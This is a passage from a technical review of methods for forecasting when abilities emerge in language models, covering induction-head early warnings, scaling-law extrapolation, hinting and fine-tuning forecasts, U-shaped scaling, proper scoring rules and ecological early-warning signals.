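| Original settings | Seeds only | 15 of 15 | 0.977 | 975 steps | 0 of 15 |
| Blind test 1 | Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0.988 | 1,012 steps | 0 of 3 |
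| Blind test 2 | A new artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0.952 | 988 steps | 0 of 3 |

These are good results, and the blind tests are stronger evidence than the original one because Howe could no longer adjust the rule. But the changes were mild, since the models had the same two-layer design and the new language followed the same plan as the old one, with a different table of word pairs.

### Runs that could never learn to copy

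The last column counts alarms on negative runs, in which the model can't learn to copy. Almost every transformer with two or more layers learns induction, so Howe had to create these runs deliberately. For the original settings, ten models trained on text with no repetition, so copying never helped them predict the next token, and five had a single layer, which is too few for an induction head.

Howe expected the previous-token head to form even in the ten models trained on text without repetition, and to cause false alarms. The head didn't form in any of them, and the highest score was 0.061. In the language used, the next token depends only on the current one, so a model gains nothing from attending to the previous token unless the text repeats.

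This made the test too easy, so Howe designed a misleading case using a language in which the next token also depends on the preceding one. The previous-token head is then useful for ordinary prediction, so its presence is much weaker evidence of copying. Two earlier designs had failed. One language was unlearnable and made the head no use for prediction, while the other required the model to learn so much else that induction didn't form within the training budget.

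In the working version, the alarm went off in all ten runs that could not learn to copy, between steps 650 and 4,400. Howe had predicted this failure and registered a fix in advance. The new rule required both the previous-token signal and a slight improvement in copying at the same evaluation. It raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs or in those with the original language. In the ten runs that learned to copy, the alarms came in the same order in which the runs learned, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

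The repair is also evidence against relying on internal signals alone, because only the combined rule worked. The internal half failed on every blocked run. The behavioral half had no forecasting value in the first experiment, and alone it gave temporary false alarms in two of the ten successful runs of the trap language. A forecaster who had tested the previous-token head only on the easy language would have trusted it.

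In total, the repaired rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. These runs were deliberately blocked, but in a real training run the harder case may be a model that has everything it needs and doesn't learn the pattern in time, as happened to some of the small Pythia models.

### From a fixed lead to a fixed fraction

A lead of 975 steps between alarm and ability is only useful if it stays the same when the training recipe changes. Howe found that halving the learning rate made the lead 2.27 times as long and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long, so a rule that assumed a fixed lead would have failed in both cases.

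Looking back over 80 runs from all the experiments, Howe noticed that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the ability. The median was 84.3%, and the range was 73.9% to 89.8%. If the alarm comes at step t, the ability should therefore appear at step T, where

1.11 · t ≤ T ≤ 1.36 · t

and the best single guess is 1.19 · t. An alarm at step 5,000 gives a forecast of 5,550 to 6,800, with 5,950 as the central value. The older rule would have given 5,825 to 6,125.

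Howe registered this formula and tested it on five new runs with a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used. All five fell inside the interval, and none of the new blocked runs set off the alarm. The interval spans the full range of 80 earlier runs, so it would be surprising if many new ones fell outside it. The ratios themselves are more informative, since all five were between 1.16 and 1.23, close to the predicted 1.19.

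The wider interval is much less precise. In the original 30 runs, the alarm typically came near step 5,500, for which the rule gives an interval of 6,105 to 7,480. That is 1,375 steps wide, not much less than the 1,750 steps between the fastest and slowest runs. The rule therefore adds little to a list of past dates for a recipe that developers have already run many times. It is more useful when the learning rate changes, because the old dates no longer apply and the formula of Aoyama and colleagues doesn't include the learning rate. If the five new runs are typical, a narrower interval would also work, but that needs another test.

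Nobody knows why the fraction is about 84%. Howe hypothesizes that different patterns in the text compete for the model's updates and delay one another. Without an explanation, there is little reason to expect the same fraction for another ability or a much larger model.

### The failures that Howe registered

Before each experiment, Howe wrote down conditions that would require dropping a claim. Four of these conditions were met, three of them in grokking experiments that used 466 small networks.

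| Claim | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Some forecaster can keep false alarms at 5% or less on arithmetic tasks | None could, because blocked runs showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before they succeeded |
| Thresholds from one grokking task work on another | They failed in both directions |
| A probe that needs no labels gives 34,200 steps of warning | It gave false alarms on new blocked runs, and in single runs it mostly detected Howe's interventions |
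| One outside clock sets the gap between alarm and ability | Learning rate and batch size both changed the gap |

A related result from the grokking experiments is probably the most useful for monitoring real training runs. On a network that learns to recognize handwritten digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before the network generalized. When Howe tested it on runs with interventions that hold the size of the weights steady, it lost most of that warning time, because the interventions disturbed the signals that had suppressed false alarms. A simpler probe still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms. A monitor tuned to avoid false alarms on a developer's usual training recipe may therefore miss an ability when the recipe changes.

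Reporting these failures makes the positive results more believable, but the evidence still comes from one person's preprint. Howe registered the predictions as dated commits in a personal public repository rather than with an outside registry, as the preprint discloses. The commit dates come from the author's computer, so they are weaker evidence than a registry's dates that the predictions preceded the data. Howe ran everything on one consumer graphics card, so another group could repeat the experiments cheaply.

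It is unclear how far the method extends. Howe tested one ability in two-layer models trained on artificial languages, and chose it because researchers already knew which attention head forms before it. Nobody knows of such a head for most abilities that worry developers. A company that trains one very large model also has no blocked runs on which to measure false alarms. Howe thinks the company could create some by removing whatever the ability needs from the training data, but this would require extra training runs and a good idea of what to remove.

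### Backtests that found less

According to Howe, most earlier work on warning signs does not include a scored forecast. The preprint gives the example of a study by Hennick and Corlouer, which derived warning signs for four kinds of abrupt change but reported no lead times or false-alarm rates. Other tests on Pythia's saved training runs have been less encouraging than Howe's and show several ways an internal signal can fail.

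The most direct approach is to forecast the weights themselves. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) used checkpoints of three Pythia models to test whether the last five changes in the weights predicted the next five. For the large weight matrices, which do most of the computation, they mostly did not. Small groups of weights were predictable for a while, and then other groups were. In the 70-million-parameter model, the direction in which weights had just moved was at times a worse-than-chance predictor of where they would move next. The paper doesn't test abilities, but its results make it unlikely that anyone could extrapolate the weights and then measure what the future model can do.

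Van der Wal and colleagues forecast final test scores from summary statistics of the weights, such as their total size and how much they vary. They used these statistics to sort the checkpoints into five states, then counted how long each run spent in each state. For the ten runs at 410 million parameters, a regression on these counts explained 99% of the variation in final scores. Two of these runs ended with unusually poor scores, and both had left the normal sequence of states long before their scores fell.

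That figure is much less impressive than it sounds. The regression fits five counts to ten runs, two of which are far from the others, and at 160 million parameters, where no run failed, it explained only 3%. More importantly, the counts came from finished runs. The forecast failed when the researchers used anything less than the first 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of training. They had also scaled each statistic by comparing the ten seeds at the same step, which a developer with a single run can't do. The training loss of the two bad runs spiked visibly, so an ordinary loss curve might have identified them too.

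Xun registered two hypotheses about how the start of an ability shifts with training and model size. The tests used six Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, with eight checkpoints and four kinds of task. The results were inconclusive for both hypotheses. The estimated effect of size was 0.24, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.87. Three of the six models showed a trend over training, and the other three showed no clear trend. A repeat on two sizes of OLMo-2 gave similar but weaker results.

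The likely reason is that the probes worked too early. At every model size, they could already identify the correct answer almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.99) at step 1,000, the first checkpoint Xun used. The models' outputs took much longer to separate right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 for the 12-billion-parameter model, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, and levelled off near 0.71 for the 1-billion-parameter model.

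These results suggest that probes are poor early-warning sensors for forecasting, although Xun concludes that they are good ones. At step 1,000, the probe gave the same reading for a model whose outputs became accurate only at the end of training as for one whose outputs never did, so a forecaster could not have used it to predict when, or whether, the ability would appear. Earlier checkpoints might show when the probe's accuracy rose. Running the same probe on an untrained network, as Griffiths and Musolesi did, would show how much of that accuracy comes from what the model learned.

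## Does anticipating a break in a trend require knowing the mechanism?

Few abilities have a known precursor like the one behind Howe's alarm, so it matters whether a forecaster can anticipate a break in a trend without understanding the mechanism. That depends on where the break comes from.

| Source of the break | Axis on which it appears | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring | Any | A model gets more digits of a sum right but scores zero until it gets them all |
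| Transition within a run | Training steps | Copying appears soon after the previous-token head forms |
| Threshold in scale | Model size or compute | An ability is missing from small models and present in large ones |
| Change of recipe | Calendar time | Scores rise faster after developers start training models to reason |

The same jump can fit two explanations. For example, researchers disagree about whether GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition was an abrupt change in the model or only in its score.

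### Jumps that come from the scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that sudden jumps in measured ability come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a benchmark gives credit for a ten-token answer only if every token is right, and a model's loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in compute. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it scores p¹⁰.

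| Relative compute | Loss per token | Average tokens right, out of 10 | Exact-match score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 61% |

The loss falls by the same factor at each step, and the number of correct tokens rises steadily. But on a 100-question test, the two smallest models would most likely score zero, so a plot of exact matches would stay flat and then jump. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found this pattern in real addition problems, where larger models got progressively more digits right.

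Critics have objected to the choice of smoother metrics because partial credit can be irrelevant. For example, a program with one wrong token may not run. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that strict scores are often the ones that matter in practice. They also found that performance on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, still jumped when they used a continuous metric based on probabilities.

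*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) adds that a smooth metric can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. If a model gives the four options of every question the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the right answers are spread evenly over the four positions, its Brier score (the squared error summed over the options, where lower is better) averages 1.02. A model that always gives each option 0.25 has a better average, 0.75, but both models ignore the question and get a quarter of the answers right.

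Another explanation is that the jumps are side effects of a more general skill. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute them to a combination of in-context learning (using examples in the prompt), memory and knowledge of language. If they are right, a forecaster would need to predict only how in-context learning improves, but that may be hard because in small models it improves abruptly when induction heads form.

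*Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still calls the suddenness contested, but a forecaster can use the argument without settling the dispute. In the example, the exact-match score s satisfies −ln s = 10 × loss, so if loss is a power law in compute, a plot of ln(−ln s) against the logarithm of compute is a straight line. This removes the jump without requiring any knowledge of how the model adds. The remaining difficulty is measuring a score as low as 0.03%.

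### Faint abilities in small models

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured very low success rates by letting a model try each question up to 100,000 times. Their method, PassUntil, stops after one or two right answers and divides that count by the number of attempts. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, fitted a scaling law to those with up to 1.5 billion, and used it to predict the success rate of the largest.

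| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (writing code), first series | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The abstract gives only the 0.05% error, the smallest of the four. A simpler version that fits one line per benchmark instead of one per question missed by 9% to 21%. The extrapolation was also short. The target had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit, or about 2.6 times the compute if the training text grew in proportion. PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide the small gains it is meant to detect.

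Snell and colleagues instead trained weak models briefly on the task itself. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four benchmarks on which the 3-billion-parameter model stayed close to chance throughout pre-training. After fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), scores began to rise at an earlier checkpoint, and more examples moved that point earlier still. They fitted

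score = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where L is the pre-training loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the loss at which the score starts to rise. The other letters are fitted constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues predicted the threshold to within 0.1 nats on all four benchmarks. They could do this with models that had used 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

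The method was also applied to Meta's LLaMA 2 on APPS, a hard coding benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.16%. The estimated loss threshold was about 0.15 nats below that model's loss, which was converted to a size of roughly 325 billion parameters (interval 250 to 500 billion). On that conversion, an error of 0.1 nats could change the predicted size by a factor of two or more. Checking the forecast would require a larger model trained on the same data.

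Snell and colleagues don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning may speed up a change inside the model, or it may bring out an ability that is already there. They contrast their lead of about 4 times in training compute with the 1,000 times that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, but OpenAI was forecasting abilities that smaller models already showed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* notes that OpenAI did not disclose its method and said that some abilities remained hard to predict.

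Hinting, which van Adrichem and colleagues used on the Delphi models, makes the problems easier and leaves the weights alone. One version puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token that the weaker model writes. They fit one formula to every model and every level of help:

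accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, σ is the usual S-shaped function, and the rest are fitted constants. F and L set the bottom of the curve, and A sets the top.

Suppose that F and L are 0, A is 1, β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 4, and that the sum in brackets is −6 for a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP and given no help. The model scores 0.25%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. It scores 1.8% with half the solution and 12% with all of it. With these values, giving a model half the solution raises its score as much as training it with ten times the compute. With such help, models of several sizes score high enough to estimate β₁, and the formula predicts that a model trained with 10²³ FLOP will score 50% with no help.

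Across all the model families and benchmarks tested, the hinted forecasts had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard accuracy curve fitted to the same models. The hinted forecasts were closer in 17 of 19 comparisons. The standard curve can fail badly when the small models score near zero. When fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted almost 100% on AIME math problems for a model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast missed by 3 points.

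Some of the accuracy may be luck. The main forecast averages the first two kinds of hint. On the Delphi models, one gave a forecast well above the true score and the other well below it, so their errors partly cancelled. The third kind did better alone, with an average error of 3.3 points, but this rose to 10.2 with one training seed per compute budget instead of three. Delphi is also the only one of the five families whose developers built it as a series differing only in scale. Every version needs reliable worked solutions or a stronger model, and a forecaster may have neither for abilities beyond today's best models.

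None of these methods looks inside the network. They assume that a small model has the ability to a slight degree, and that the ability will grow with scale according to the same formula.

### Running a model or analyzing it

The 2022 forum post *The limited upside of interpretability* gives a general reason to rely on tests of this kind. It compares large networks to ecosystems, whose behavior often can't be predicted without letting them run. If future AI systems are like this, the most efficient way to predict how one will behave in some environment is to run it there, and a detailed account of its circuits will take a lot of work and add little. Coarse models can still make reliable predictions, as the gas laws do without tracking each molecule, but only about a few quantities.

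The first reply is that someone who knows roughly how the game-playing program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its every move without running it. Knowledge of a network's internals might similarly support coarse predictions, even if detailed ones are out of reach.

The post's argument is strongest for a model that already exists. Capability forecasts concern models that haven't been trained yet, so nobody can run them. Forecasters can only run smaller models under altered conditions or measure something inside those models, and the difficulty of predicting complex systems isn't a reason to prefer either option. Scaling laws are coarse but do predict loss, so at least some results of training can be predicted without doing the full training run.

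### Curves that turn around

A falling curve poses a harder problem than a flat one. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) examines tasks, submitted to a contest, on which larger models did worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on 6 of 11 contest tasks the decline reversed in sufficiently large models, so extending the trend from smaller models would have given the wrong direction. Performance can also improve with size and then get worse, as it did on a test of prompt injection, in which the input contains instructions the model should not follow.

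One explanation for the U shape is that a task contains an easier, misleading task, which models learn first. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) describes an MMLU question that asks where heat doesn't flow from. On average, smaller models assigned a probability of 0.29 to the answer that would be right without the "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct answer.

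A flat average can also hide such reversals. Wu and Lo sorted the MMLU questions by difficulty and plotted the results of 56 models against compute. As compute increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. For a while the two trends roughly canceled out, and overall accuracy began to rise quickly when both were rising.

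Wu and Lo made a forecast from this by fitting separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, using only models below the point where accuracy takes off, and averaging the two. The forecast predicted the rise on MMLU, which an S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy missed. But they had located the takeoff by eye on the complete curve, and they chose a parabola for the hard questions and a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy ones after seeing the shapes. A parabola fitted to a decline that is slowing down must eventually turn upward, so much of the forecast came from the choice of curve.

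To predict a reversal, a forecaster needs an explanation for the decline. If small models ignore the word "not", scores should recover once models can handle negation, which is easy to test separately. This explanation requires knowledge of the task but no measurement of activations. Changing the prompt can also provide a clue to a reversal. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, adding one worked example to the prompt turned every declining curve into a flat or U-shaped one.

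### When a second method takes over

Hu and colleagues could measure some abilities with PassUntil but could not forecast them. They tested models on eight tasks that required following an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, performance improved faster with model size than the scaling law predicted. The other three had too few measurable scores to judge.

They considered two explanations for growth that speeds up. In the first, a task has several steps, and success at each step follows the law. They proved that growth then slows with size, because the hardest step sets the limit, so this explanation fails. In the second, the network contains several circuits that can each solve the task, and the best one decides the answer. Growth then speeds up when a better circuit takes over. In an invented example, circuit A follows −ln s = 6 · N^(−0.1) and circuit B follows −ln s =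 12 · N^(−0.6), where N is relative model size.

| Relative size | Success with circuit A | Success with circuit B | Measured score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 0.54% | 0.54% | 0.54% |
| 16 | 1.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 64 | 1.9% | 37% | 37% |

A forecaster who fits the law to sizes 1 and 4 will predict 1.9% at size 64, when the true score is 37%. Sampling more attempts per question won't fix the forecast, because A succeeds about 400 times as often as B in the smallest model, so B barely affects the score. This is the clearest case for measuring internals, since a researcher who could find B in the smallest model and measure how fast it improves would have a warning that the score doesn't provide.

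The evidence that this happens in real models is weak. A curve that assumes two circuits fit the scores better than the simple law, but it has twice as many constants. Hu and colleagues did not look for the circuits and call their test of the idea superficial, but they conclude that predicting this kind of ability will require understanding how it works.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a jump in a benchmark score doesn't establish that an ability is emergent. They say that in physics and biology, a property is emergent when a system reorganizes so that a simpler description predicts its behavior, as when fluid dynamics replaces a description of each molecule's motion. A conventional program also goes from useless to working when someone adds its last missing piece, without any such reorganization. They would call an ability emergent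 only if researchers could show a matching change inside the network, such as a new compressed representation that the model uses.

This is mainly a claim about when to use the word, and a forecast of a score can be right whether or not the network has reorganized. But Krakauer and colleagues also say that nobody knows in advance which tasks a language model will master simply by growing and which require a change in its internal structure. This matters for forecasting because anyone who extrapolates a trend assumes that growth is enough. Baherwani and colleagues did find a structural change, with attention heads switching to new patterns as abilities appeared, but they saw it only after the abilities had arrived.

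### The faster progress since 2024

The acceleration since 2024 was an important break in the trend, so it is a test of both positions. It followed the release of reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, and simple extrapolation failed to predict it in either Epoch AI's index or METR's time horizons.

Behavioral results suggested that written reasoning mattered. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed step-by-step prompting among the techniques that start to help only at large scale. That same year, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* reported that intermediate reasoning steps brought substantial gains and turned many U-shaped curves into rising ones. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that training models to reason well might raise scores further, but neither paper predicted how large the gain would be or when a developer would achieve it.

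PassUntil, fine-tuning and hinting would have been little help as published, because they all forecast the performance of a larger model trained in the same way as the smaller ones. Snell and colleagues warn that their predictions may not transfer to models trained differently. Fine-tuning comes closest to what was needed, because it shows how much a weak model can improve with extra training. Someone who had fine-tuned 2023 models on long worked solutions and found unusually large gains on hard math would have had good reason to expect a break.

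The best-known studies of model internals from before the break could not have shown that it was coming. Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads and Hoogland and colleagues' work on the LLC followed models as they learned to predict text, and neither included training with rewards for correct answers. Information that a model holds but fails to use would be a more relevant signal. Ravulapalli and Chadha later found a case of this in an OLMo-2 base model, but on a simple memory task, which is weak evidence about long chains of reasoning.

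An accurate measurement of unused ability, internal or behavioral, might have helped a forecaster estimate how much there was to gain, but it would not have shown when the break would come. The break came when developers changed how they trained models, and its date depended on when a developer found a training method that worked. Neither the score curves nor the weights of earlier models record that decision.

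## What test would show that an internal metric adds to a behavioral forecast?

To find out whether an internal metric is worth measuring, a forecaster can fit one forecast to the behavioral data alone, fit a second to the same data plus the metric, and score both on outcomes that neither fit used. Statisticians call such models nested, because the first is the second with the metric's coefficient set to zero. The metric's incremental predictive value (IPV) is the average improvement in score:

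IPV = (1/n) · Σᵢ [S(Fᵢ, yᵢ) − S(Gᵢ, yᵢ)]

Here n is the number of unseen outcomes, yᵢ is what happened in case i, Fᵢ is the behavioral forecast, Gᵢ is the forecast that also uses the metric, and S is a penalty, so lower values are better. A positive IPV means that the metric improved the forecasts.

The test needs new outcomes because adding a metric never worsens the fit to the data used to estimate its coefficient, even if the metric is random noise. On new data, a useless metric usually makes the forecast slightly worse. Howe compared the previous-token head with a loss threshold, each used alone, which doesn't show what the head adds for someone who already follows the loss.

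### Choosing the score

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers developed such rules into a general method in the 1970s, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology.

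Two strictly proper scoring rules suit yes-or-no events. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The logarithmic score is −ln p, where p is the probability given to what happened, as in a language model's loss. In an invented example, an ability appears in 5 of 10 unseen runs. The behavioral data don't distinguish the runs, so the behavioral forecast gives each one 50%. An internal metric flags five runs, and the ability appears in four of those and in one of the other five.

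| Forecast | Flagged runs | Other runs | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavior only | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Behavior plus metric | 80% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Behavior plus metric, overconfident | 99% | 1% | 0.196 | 0.929 |

The metric's IPV is 0.09 on the Brier score. The overconfident version uses the same signal, but it beats the behavioral forecast on the Brier score and loses on the logarithmic score, which penalizes near-certain mistakes much more heavily. Researchers should choose the scoring rule before they see the outcomes.

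For dates, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score:

E|X − y| − ½ · E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and y is the step at which the ability appeared. The score is a penalty measured in steps, and for a forecast that names a single step it equals the absolute error. If a forecast spreads its probability evenly over an interval of width w, and outcomes also fall evenly across that interval, the average score is w/6. Howe's alarm narrowed the forecast from 1,750 steps to 300, so under this simplified assumption the average score would fall from about 290 steps to 50.

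Improper scoring rules can be badly misleading. Gneiting and Raftery tested forecasts of sea-level pressure based on five runs of a weather model. The runs' spread was too narrow for the errors that occurred, so they multiplied it by a factor and looked for the one that scored best over 16,015 forecasts. Under four proper rules, the best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41. Under a rule that rewards only the height of the forecast curve at the true value, it was 0.05, which narrows an already overconfident forecast to near certainty.

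Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals, isn't a sufficient test either. Gneiting and Raftery simulated three methods for making 95% intervals, and all three covered about 95% of outcomes. The method with the narrowest intervals (3.79 wide on average) scored worse than the next narrowest (4.00), because its intervals shrank to a single point when uncertainty was greatest.

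### Why a high correlation proves little

Almost everything changes during training, so a metric can correlate strongly with an ability and contain nothing that the scores don't. Let B be the behavioral forecast, M the metric and Y the outcome. In a linear model, adding M raises the share of variance explained by

(r_MY − r_MB · r_BY)² / (1 − r_MB²)

where each r is the correlation between the two quantities named. Suppose that the behavioral forecast has a correlation of 0.95 with the outcome, which leaves 9.75% of the variance unexplained.

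| Added metric | Correlation with outcome | Correlation with behavioral forecast | Variance still unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metric 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 9.74% |
| Metric 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.75% |

A useful internal metric predicts the errors of the behavioral forecast. Only metric 2 improves the forecast, although metric 1 would attract far more attention.

Correlation also ignores when the information arrived, which is why Howe's loss threshold matched the previous-token head on ranking even though it gave almost no warning. Researchers can account for timing by issuing both forecasts at the same step and reporting the IPV separately for each lead time. A drop in loss just before the event then doesn't count toward a forecast made 1,000 steps before it.

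### What to settle before the test

The event being forecast needs an absolute threshold. Howe twice defined an event as reaching half of a run's best score and had to abandon the definition both times, because a single outlier late in training can raise the maximum and change when the event occurs. Howe's later rule for the small models required a copy advantage of at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. The definition should also cover abilities that fade. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly lost its induction heads, and its best score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

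The behavioral baseline has to be as strong as researchers can make it. It should include past scores, the loss on the tokens that require the ability, success rates measured over many attempts, and the training settings. It should also be tuned as much as the internal metric. If the metric is a probe, the baseline should also include a classifier trained on the model's answer scores.

An added input can also improve a forecast for the wrong reason. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) describes a protocol that guards against this by fixing in advance what researchers must report if the forecast that uses market notices wins. They split the Brier score into reliability, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, and resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. If most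 of the gain comes from reliability, they must attribute it to recalibration and not to the content of the notices. An internal metric could likewise improve a forecast just by correcting an overconfident baseline. A simple control is to repeat the comparison after shuffling the metric among runs at the same training step. Any gain that remains doesn't come from the metric's information about individual runs.

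Researchers should freeze the rules before the outcomes exist, in a place they don't control. The researchers in the electricity study froze their protocol on their own machines and published digital fingerprints of the files. The paper acknowledges that the fingerprints prove the files haven't changed, but not when they were frozen. The researchers made 44 dated amendments before the final version and opened the test data once, but every price spike in that data had happened before the first freeze. Howe's commits don't prove their dates either, but Howe wrote the rules before training the test models. For forecasts of released models, depositing the rules with an outside registry before the release would establish both when they were frozen and that the outcomes came later.

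A second test has to follow a change in the training recipe, because developers change recipes often and Howe's best-tuned monitors lost most of their warning time after such a change. One of Howe's rules did better, keeping a median of 12,400 steps of warning. It combined a probe with limits on the size of the weights, and the limits came from earlier papers instead of from a fit.

The test also needs runs in which the ability never appears, and not all of them should count the same way. Howe distinguishes runs that ended too early, runs that settled on the wrong structure, and runs that the researcher deliberately blocked. If a run would have learned the ability with more training, an alarm on it may be right, and counting that alarm as false would penalize a good metric.

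### When researchers study only the systems that changed

Ecologists faced this problem before AI researchers did. Some lakes, fisheries and grasslands shift abruptly from one state to another. Near certain tipping points, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations should get larger and each measurement should be more like the one before it. Ecologists therefore proposed rising variance and rising autocorrelation as general warning signs that don't require a model of the particular system.

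Much of the early evidence came from historical records of systems that had collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor’s Fallacy*, tested the effect of selecting records this way. They simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so no population was approaching a tipping point. Some died out anyway by chance. The researchers took 266 of these, cut each record off just before the collapse, and computed the usual warning signs. Variance and autocorrelation rose more often in these records than in a random sample from the same simulation.

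This happens because a population can collapse by chance only through a string of losses close together, which looks like rising variance and autocorrelation. Boettiger and Hastings point out that a population at that stage would most likely have recovered, so a forecast of collapse would usually have been wrong. They compare the mistake of counting these collapses as successful warnings to a criminal trial in which the prosecution argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a description. In a city of millions, several innocent people might match, so the match alone doesn't establish guilt.

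AI researchers make the same selection when they pick an ability that appeared, then look back and find an internal change. This is a concern because attention heads may find their patterns by random search. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) argues that a chance transition has to happen quickly, so any warning must be equally brief. If heads do find their patterns by chance, an internal metric may move only while the ability is already appearing.

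Other ecological work did include systems that never changed. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilize its food web, and monitored an adjacent lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete. This is encouraging, but the study had only one altered lake and one comparison lake, and the researchers knew which one they were altering.

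In the larger test, most early warning signs did no better than chance. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used plankton records from nine lakes, divided into 44 series with a transition and 242 without. They chose the data processing that gave the most correct predictions in the lakes that changed, which favored the warning signs. Signs that combined several species did slightly better than those based on one, and a machine-learning model trained to recognize tipping points did poorly. Few of the abrupt changes fitted the type of tipping point that the theory describes.

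False alarms can also be systematic. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the warning signs but never have a critical transition. Howe's trap language is a small example, since the previous-token head formed in every run that couldn't learn to copy. The ecological signs worked consistently in simulations but mostly failed on field data. So far, the best results for internal warnings come from small artificial models, and a forecaster should expect a similar drop in reliability outside those models until someone shows otherwise.

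### How many runs are enough?

If a rule raises no false alarms in n negative runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true false-alarm rate is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. If all n intervals contain their outcomes, the same formula gives 1 − p as the lower bound on coverage.

| Result | What it still allows |
| --- | --- |
| No false alarms in 5 runs | A false-alarm rate up to 45% |
| No false alarms in 33 runs | Up to 8.7% |
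| No false alarms in 59 runs | Up to 5% |
| No false alarms in 299 runs | Up to 1% |
| 10 of 10 intervals cover the outcome | True coverage as low as 74% |
| 9 of 10 intervals cover the outcome | True coverage as low as 61% |

Howe's 33 blocked runs are in the second row, and the first blind test is in the fifth. One false alarm raises the number of runs needed for the 1% bound from 299 to 473. The bounds also assume that the negative runs are a fair sample of the runs the monitor will later be used on, which is doubtful for runs that the researcher blocked on purpose.

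The difference between a 9% and a 1% false-alarm rate matters most when abilities are rare. If a developer monitors many possible abilities, 1 in 50 of them will appear in the next stretch of training, and the alarm detects 90% of those, then only 17% of alarms are correct at a 9% false-alarm rate, compared with 65% at a 1% rate. An alarm can be unlikely in any given negative run and still be wrong most of the time, and overlooking this is the prosecutor's fallacy.

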